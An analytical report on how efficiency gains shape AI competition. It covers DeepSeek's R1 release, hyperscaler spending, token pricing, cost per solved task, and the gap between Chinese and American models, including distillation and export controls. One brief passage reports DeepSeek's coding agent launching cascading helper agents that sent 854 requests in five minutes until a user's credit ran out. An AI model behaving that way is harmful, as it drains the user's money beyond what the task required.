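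The length of task a model can finish is a measure without a limit. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader always has 90 times the follower's effective compute, so it makes half as many errors per step:

| Follower's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Difference in success rate per step | Longest task the follower finishes half the time | Longest task the leader finishes half the time |
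|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 7 steps | 14 steps |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 693 steps | 1,386 steps |

The two models end up almost the same for a customer who checks every step, but the leader's model is always twice as good for one who wants to hand over the longest possible job. Chess is similar. A cheap phone can now beat any human player, but a stronger program on better hardware can still beat the phone.

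Even when developers converge, the gap between them often widens first. Fogelson and colleagues warn that this period could be long. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach skills not found in human text.

### Markets that reward the leader

Pilz and colleagues describe how a leader could profit from a very small advantage. In direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may win most of the reward, so a follower could lose every contest even if its model improves every year.

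A leader can also keep its customers after it loses its technical advantage. Google has built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good rival inconvenient. Early profits and a large user base also let a leader spread its fixed costs over more answers. Smaller developers may respond by specializing. Pilz and colleagues cite models for finance, coding and role-playing that outperformed GPT-4 in their fields while scoring well below it on general tests.

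### Released weights

In the basic model, developers can use only the language models they can train themselves. When a company releases a language model's parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use it without paying for training. The lag then depends on when someone chooses to release a comparable model, rather than on the user's training budget.

Released weights also make further development cheaper. A developer that downloads DeepSeek-V3 does not need the chip time for that model's final training run, and can repeat the R1 stage for about $0.3 million if it knows the method. It may still be unable to build the next frontier model, which requires new experiments and a larger run.

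This kind of access depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Baidu abandoned its closed approach with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

### What each side has to show

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that Chinese engineers innovated because they had less compute, and that their success undermines the belief that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of it. An article in Just Security argues that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important, because American companies can apply the same gains to much larger clusters. Both arguments are consistent with a cheap model matching last year's frontier, so DeepSeek's success alone doesn't show which is right.

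The claim that efficiency helps followers catch up needs evidence that they are getting closer to the leaders while the compute gap stays the same or widens. That evidence should include measures without a maximum score, because scores on old tests converge near the maximum even if followers are not catching up. It also needs to show that followers could keep up if leaders stopped offering the models from which others learn.

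The claim that efficiency favors the largest developers needs evidence that leaders turn their savings into stronger models, and that the extra performance is valuable enough to pay for. It also depends on leaders continuing to grow their compute at least as fast as followers, or keeping important methods secret for long periods.

The gap in ability between a leader and a follower can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower six months behind has about a third as much. If that growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same lag leaves the follower with a tenth as much.

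## How competitors responded to cheaper models

Investors had to choose between these two arguments in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed nearly as good as OpenAI's best and cost far less to use. They first responded by selling shares in companies that make AI chips.

### The release of DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek announced R1 and described it as performing on par with OpenAI's o1. It released the model's parameters under the MIT License, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model. DeepSeek also allowed other developers to train models on R1's outputs and released six smaller models distilled from it.

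Buyers who didn't want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek by the token. VentureBeat compared the prices at the time:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15 | $60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |

R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1 for both input and output tokens. A question with 2,000 tokens of input and 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost 33 cents with o1 and about 1.2 cents with R1.

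Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, January 27, erasing $589 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day (Investing.com, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). Broadcom dropped more than 19%, and the American shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15% (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, Fortune, 2025). Many investors had heard that DeepSeek trained its model for $6 million, a figure that covered only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3.

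Investors who sold reasoned that if a developer could get the same performance with less computation, the large technology companies would buy fewer chips, a conclusion that State Street's *No Let-up in Capital Expenditures* (2025) describes as having seemed unavoidable. Others expected cheaper AI to attract more use, the rebound that Jevons described for coal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that DeepSeek would add to demand by making AI cheaper and prompting new lines of research, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Nvidia praised R1 as an example of test-time scaling, in which a model gives better answers by using more compute on each one. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this view, but R1 did write thousands of tokens before answering, so it needed more chip time per question than an ordinary chatbot of the same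 size.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft published their spending plans within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares. Before R1, investors had expected the four companies' capital spending to grow by an average of 23% in 2025, and after the announcements they expected 40%, according to Deepwater Asset Management's *Investors Still Doubt That the AI Hardware Trade Is Alive and Well*. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, while analysts had forecast about $60 billion, as Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025) reported.

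These early plans are weak evidence that cheap AI raises demand, because companies prepare budgets over months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had committed to spending $80 billion a few days before the shares fell. Investors were not reassured, and by February 7 Deepwater's group of seven AI hardware companies had recovered only about a third of its losses.

Later spending is harder to dismiss:

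| Year | Forecasts and plans | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $300 billion, if the 23% growth expected before R1 is applied to 2024 spending; over $320 billion in the companies' own plans of February 2025 | $416 billion spent |
| 2026 | Almost $500 billion in analysts' forecasts of January 2026; over $640 billion after the companies announced their plans | $720–740 billion planned as of October 2026 |

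The $416 billion comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the analysts' forecast for 2026 from Otto (2026), *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*, and the companies' 2026 plans from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. The totals do not all cover the same companies (Otto's includes Apple), but the differences are far too small to explain the gap. Vanguard's total rose 73% in 2025, about three times the growth investors had expected before R1. Wells Fargo analysts, quoted by Fortune (2026), likewise calculated that spending growth had beaten forecasts made a year earlier by 50 percentage points.

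Spending on chips rose, contrary to the prediction that efficient models would soon reduce it, but efficiency did not necessarily cause the increase. The companies buying the chips were also competing to build the strongest models, and nobody can observe what they would have spent if DeepSeek had never released R1.

By late 2026 investors worried instead about whether revenue would ever cover the spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Their combined market value dropped by almost $900 billion after they published those results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times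 report. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data center companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

Customers do not seem to be cutting back on AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, conducted between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it. Even if cheaper models reduced the need for chips, spending would fall slowly, because Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

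### DeepSeek's position in late 2026

DeepSeek has gained users but lost its place near the top of the rankings. In January 2025, its R1 model ranked second on a quality index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point behind o1. In October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranked 14th on Artificial Analysis's current index, according to *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (宋, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu. V4.1-Flash is a small, cheap model, so the comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, but the company had not replaced its larger V4-Pro in almost seven months.

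The low price attracted heavy use. Developers on OpenRouter sent 24.5% of their requests to DeepSeek in the week of October 5 to 11, more than they sent to any other company, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). In the second week of November they sent V4.1-Flash 59.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as two months earlier, according to the Korean news article *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* from OhmyNews.

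DeepSeek did not have enough chips to meet this demand. On November 16 it limited how much free users could do each day and gave priority to paying customers. It also charges twice as much at peak hours as at other times, and bills separately for tools such as web search. In 2026 it raised outside investment for the first time, about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion). OhmyNews reports that the largest share will go to DeepSeek's own data centers, even though the company's efficiency had seemed to make large data centers unnecessary.

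DeepSeek's price advantage in China has also shrunk. During off-peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens. 宋 lists the same prices for a MiniMax model and lower prices, 0.8 and 2.8 yuan, for a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

### Lower prices and thinner margins

Rivals have cut the prices of their cheaper models much more than those of their best ones. Amazon's cloud service announced prices up to 80% lower for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, according to the AI Radar headline *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*. Google is selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until the end of 2026, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, according to Amplifying, a site that lists model prices. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3, or $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let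 it use their text for training. In exchange for the discount, Meta gets data, which is valuable to a developer that is running out of good training text.

The price of matching o1 has collapsed since R1 appeared, but the best models still cost a similar amount per token. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1 before R1. Buyers who always want one of the best models also use more tokens than they did then.

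A developer that lowers its prices earns less on each token unless its costs fall as well. Suppose it charges $10 for a million tokens that cost $4 to produce. If a cheaper rival forces it to cut the price to $5, its profit per million tokens falls from $6 to $1, and it has to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same total profit. If better methods then cut its costs tenfold, to 40 cents, its profit per million tokens rises to $4.60, and it needs to sell only about 30% more tokens than before the price cut to earn that total.

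Meta is counting on this kind of recovery. Fitzgerald quotes the company telling investors that its Muse models need a lot of compute to run, and that it expects their cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. Muse could then be profitable if it brings in enough revenue.

Developers keep their costs private, so the best evidence that margins have thinned is the indirect estimate in *The Price of Progress*. Companies with other businesses can accept thin margins for longer than companies that sell only AI models. Amazon, for example, can also earn money by renting servers to its model customers. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that Amazon was pricing its Nova 2 models below comparable ones from OpenAI and Google.

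### Weights that other companies can host

A developer loses control of a model's price once it releases the weights. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-R1* lists four companies selling access to R1, including DeepSeek. Competition among them keeps the price close to the cost of running the model. Developers of closed models then have trouble charging more for models that are no better.

R1's success also encouraged rivals, including Baidu, to release their models' weights. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model*. Amazon is aiming it at businesses that want an American alternative to Chinese models.

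Amazon's license for Ergo is more restrictive than DeepSeek's for V4.1-Flash. Customers can run, change and redistribute Ergo without a fee, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Large cloud companies therefore cannot freely undercut Amazon's price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. V4.1-Flash has an MIT License, so anyone can sell access to it (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026).

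A server with few users wastes most of its capacity, so few customers will save money by running such large models on their own machines. Most customers benefit indirectly, because they can switch hosts if theirs raises its price. But Ergo's advertised speeds depend on Amazon's own chips, so it may run slower elsewhere.

### Cheap models for routine work

Customers can use more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work between Anthropic and OpenAI models. Copilot Fusion scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 alone and cost half as much per task. Alongside Ergo, Amazon introduced similar tools for routing requests.

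The OpenRouter figures are consistent with customers using cheap models for most requests. In the October week when DeepSeek received 24.5% of requests, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, including about 3.9% for Anthropic. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the whole market probably looks different.

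Even on OpenRouter, a company can earn more than a cheaper rival from far fewer requests. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If all of Anthropic's requests went to that model, and requests to both companies were equally long, Anthropic would have earned about four times as much from input as DeepSeek with less than a sixth as many requests. A cheap rival can take most of the volume while the leader keeps much of the revenue, as long as the leader's model is clearly better at something customers will pay for.

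### Cost per solved task

The price of an attempt says little about value if the attempt often fails. A fairer measure is

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Published figures usually give the cost per attempt. Artificial Analysis, for example, divides the total cost of its main index by the number of tasks, including those the model failed.

Two late-2026 releases show how much the correction matters. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 59 on a coding agent index, roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 58. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. In the table, the index score stands in for a success rate, which is only approximate because the index combines several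 tests.

| Test | Model | Cost per attempt | Success | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent index | Gemini 4 Neon | $6.86 | 59% | $11.60 |
| Coding agent index | Claude Opus 5.5 | $12.61 | 58% | $21.70 |
| Coding agent index | Claude Fable 5.2 | $15.47 | 58% | $26.70 |
| Amazon's software tasks | Ergo | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.20 |
| Amazon's software tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.58 | 58.6% | $2.70 |
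| Amazon's software tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | about $14.10 | 85.3% | $16.50 |

Neon is the better buy on this evidence because it solves as much as its rivals at about half the cost. Ergo's advantage over Opus 5.5 shrinks from tenfold to about 7.7-fold, which is still large.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a customer can try again after a failure. That often doesn't work, because a model that fails a task once may fail it every time. Suppose each model gets one attempt at 100 tasks. Ergo solves about 65 for $141, and Opus 5.5 solves about 85 for $1,410. The extra 20 solved tasks cost $1,269, or about $64 each. Opus 5.5 is the better buy if a solved task is worth more than $64 to the customer. At $100 an hour, $64 pays for less than 40 minutes of an engineer's time.

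Checking the work also costs money. If a person spends *h* dollars checking each attempt, and the customer retries until the task is solved, the cost per solved task becomes

(cost per attempt + *h*) ÷ success rate.

Ergo and Opus 5.5 then cost the same when *h*, the cost of having a person check one attempt, is about $40, or 24 minutes at $100 an hour. Above that, Ergo costs more, because a person has to check so many of its failed attempts. Ergo's code may also take longer to check, since it scored 32.1 on Amazon's measure of code quality, against 49.6 for Opus 5.5.

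A customer who can test results automatically can do better by using both models. If Ergo tries every task and Opus 5.5 tries only the 34.6% that Ergo fails, the average cost is $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or about $6.30 a task. That is less than half the cost of using Opus 5.5 for everything, and the combination solves at least as many tasks. If a person has to check the results, the saving disappears once each check costs more than about $23.

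Ergo, the cheaper model, performs worst on long tasks. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Ergo solved 20.5%, Opus 5.5 solved 60.1% and Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. If an attempt with Ergo still cost a tenth as much as one with Opus 5.5, Ergo would be only about 3.4 times cheaper per solved task, and it would leave about 80% of the tasks unsolved. On DeepSWE, a public test of software work, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, so paying more for Opus 5.5 would bring no benefit on that kind of work. Amazon ran most of these comparisons itself, so buyers may want to repeat them on their own work.

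Low token prices can also hide a high cost per attempt. One user asked DeepSeek's coding agent to analyze three links to software projects. 宋 reports that over three turns of conversation, the agent started helper agents that started others, and together they sent 854 requests in about five minutes, until the user's credit ran out. Developers have begun to compete on cost per attempt as well. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max uses almost half as many tokens per attempt in agent tests, with a higher score, and costs 58% less per task.

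## How far efficiency has closed the gap between Chinese and American developers

Chinese developers are the clearest case of followers competing with less compute, because American export rules limit the chips they can buy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The gap in ability is much smaller. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. If so, much of Chinese developers' apparent advantage in efficiency comes from following.

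### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model had the ability that the best Chinese model has today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this with the time a follower will need to reach the current frontier, a forecast that depends on guesses about future chips and staff.

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI. The measured gap depends on when companies happen to release models. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3, passing OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) four months after that model's release but falling short of o1 (142.7), which was one month old. The first Chinese model to pass o1 in Epoch AI's list seems to be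 a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025, seven months after o1.

The choice of tests matters even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability and each question a difficulty, much as the ECI does for whole tests, and gave equal weight to five fields. Its comparison over time covers 16 tests and 35 models. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public:

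| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard cybersecurity challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

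V4-Pro looks as strong as Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science questions, where all the models score near the maximum, and clearly weaker on the rest. On CAISI's overall scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led V4-Pro by 460 points, so its odds were about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek's price advantage was smaller than its reputation suggests. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on questions that both answered correctly. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. OpenAI, which has far more chips than DeepSeek, was selling a model of similar ability at almost as low a price.

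Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment similarly found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to *China is having another AI moment*, a June 2026 Hindustan Times article. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be teaching to the test without meaning to. Private tests are probably the better guide for work that no public test resembles.

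In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in the first half of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 near the top of the four-to-seven-month range.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but it had dropped to ninth by September. Moonshot compared it to Anthropic's Claude Fable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China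 AI Competition* puts the difference at about six months.

By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and cites an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests, which hurt Chinese models slightly, so new American progress doesn't account for all of the 18-point gap.

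A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the frontier in early 2026, a gap of 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, so a four-month lag suggests that the frontier had sped up.

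All these figures use public release dates. ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How following saves compute

ChinaTalk calls following other developers "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to avoid the wind. Drafting can save compute in several ways.

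A leader discards most of the many ideas it tries. A follower can skip some of those experiments by starting with the ideas that worked, which it learns about from papers, blog posts, former employees and gossip. The saving is only partial, because Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have a lot left to find out.

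Knowing that an approach works helps other developers even without the details. After OpenAI showed o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. Following a leader can also set a company's direction. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that, according to a person familiar with DeepSeek, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if not for ChatGPT.

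Distillation lets a follower obtain the results of a leader's reinforcement learning. For example, if a leader's model needs 1,000 attempts of 4,000 tokens each to find a good solution to a hard problem, the leader has to generate four million tokens. A follower can then get a solution from the finished model with 4,000 tokens, which the leader's chips generate. This saving has grown as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projects 55% for late 2026.

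Followers can also wait for prices to fall. Frontier developers pay a premium for new training environments (simulated tasks on which models practice), which sellers often offer more widely and cheaply months later.

Finally, Chinese developers learn from each other's open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, argues that this sharing lets them work near the frontier despite their shortage of compute. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Sharing does less to close the gap than the other channels, because American companies can read the same papers and download the same weights.

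### How much distillation contributes

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's first detailed disclosure, in which the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on coding agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of them.

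These campaigns could have produced a lot of training text. Epoch AI's author, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, Alibaba collected about 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models.

IFP has made the most careful estimate of how many months distillation saves Chinese developers. Based on how models' ability has risen with compute in the past, it calculates that the 16-fold difference in compute alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

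A 16-fold compute disadvantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lag, each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation therefore have the same effect as multiplying Chinese compute by four, which is how 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it. This rate is plausible. It implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which could come from fourfold growth in physical compute and a threefold gain from better methods. Both are within the usual range of estimates for the frontier.

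Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold gain from distillation rests partly on Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods used to train it, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. These estimates are not fully independent because IFP and Epoch AI both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

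The ChinaTalk article estimates that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than IFP's 6.5 months, because IFP counts only distillation. The article uses this larger benefit to arrive at 13 to 14 months.

Some researchers think these estimates give distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It says Chinese companies copy because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write examples, and that they could pay Chinese experts if they had to. DeepSeek attributed nearly all of V4.1-Flash's gains from reinforcement learning to its own training tasks, which fits this argument. But a good starting point also reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs,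 because a model that can already solve some of the tasks wastes fewer attempts. The objection therefore justifies lowering the estimates of distillation's contribution, but not dismissing that contribution entirely.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that developers mostly use other companies' models to clean up and refine data they already have, and that the three companies Anthropic accused seem to have gotten very mixed value from their use of Claude. Anthropic's count of messages is weak evidence of how useful each one was. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to attributing three companies' practice to a whole country.

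Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 not to distill other companies' models, because copying could close the gap with those companies but would make it hard to overtake them. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is one company's account, and The Information reported another motive, avoiding trouble with the White House.

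A larger test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers began in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that collect answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months, their models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027.

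The barriers to copying American models may not hold. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. When a model works as an agent, the user can still see the files it edits and the commands it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A developer that is behind can copy those steps and check the resulting code with automatic tests. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the American frontier in coding.

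### What a shortage of chips still limits

A developer that follows others needs less compute to match an existing model. Following saves much less compute on research, very large training runs and serving users.

Under Ryan Greenblatt's equation, with equal staff, 16 times as much research compute gives about 3.5 times as much progress in methods. A developer working alone at that disadvantage would fall further behind every year. Chinese developers have kept a roughly steady lag since 2023, which is good evidence that they gain a great deal from others' research, however much of that gain comes from distillation. They do not make up the difference with more staff. In another ChinaTalk article, Zilan Qian of the research organization GovAI writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019,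 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Large training runs need many chips in one place, or at sites linked by very fast connections. In November 2026, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). At the same utilization, a training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for a week would take about 14 weeks at Horinger. A developer can split a run between sites, but moving data between them then becomes a problem.

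Electricity does not limit Chinese sites. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips. But Qian notes that spare electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei also lacks fast memory. Only about 16% of its AI chips made in 2026 use Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

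Serving users is easier to do on weaker chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | up to 50 × 10^15 | 25-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | about 20 TB/s | 5-fold |
| Memory size | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2-fold |

The speed at which a model generates an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips trail by a factor of five rather than 25. DeepSeek's compressed cache and small number of active parameters reduce memory traffic further. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is the best evidence so far that efficient design can make Chinese chips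 useful for a popular service. But it is about running a small model, so it shows little about whether Huawei's chips could train a frontier model.

Chinese developers are still short of computing capacity. DeepSeek had to limit free users in November, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Chinese companies also have less money to buy more capacity, as the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

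### The dispute over export controls

After R1 appeared, critics of the export rules argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese developers put efficiency at the center of their research "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek's designs support this. The company trained V3 on chips with slowed connections, wrote software to hide the delay, and invented a way to shrink the cache.

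A shortage of compute may well lead researchers to focus on saving it, but there is little sign that it makes them improve faster overall. A writer at Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models while they had plenty of compute. If a shortage sped up progress, the Chinese lag should have shrunk year after year, but it has moved up and down around seven months. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a company with many chips can save compute too.

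Supporters of the rules answer that Chinese developers succeeded with chips they bought before the rules took effect or obtained by getting around them. DeepSeek's history supports the first claim. Its parent, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek also had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many H20s, a weaker chip and the only one of its generation that Nvidia could then sell in China. They said the delay in tightening the rules was the key to DeepSeek's large cluster. V3's final training run used only 2,048 H800s, but the experiments behind it needed more.

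Chinese companies have kept getting American chips since then. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says they get around the shortage partly by smuggling chips and remotely using machines abroad. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with false labels.

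Chinese developers have gained computing power by renting chips abroad. US export rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting them in other countries. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. According to CFR, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, using data taken from American models.

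These cases weaken the claim that DeepSeek or Moonshot proved the controls useless, since the controls did not fully apply to the chips they used. Changes in enforcement provide better evidence. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. When the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on renting in late 2026, data centers in the region had unused capacity, and Z.ai's delays followed. Controls seem to reduce the supply of compute when governments enforce them. It is harder to tell whether the smaller supply will widen the gap in ability, because the American defenses against distillation arrived at almost the same time.

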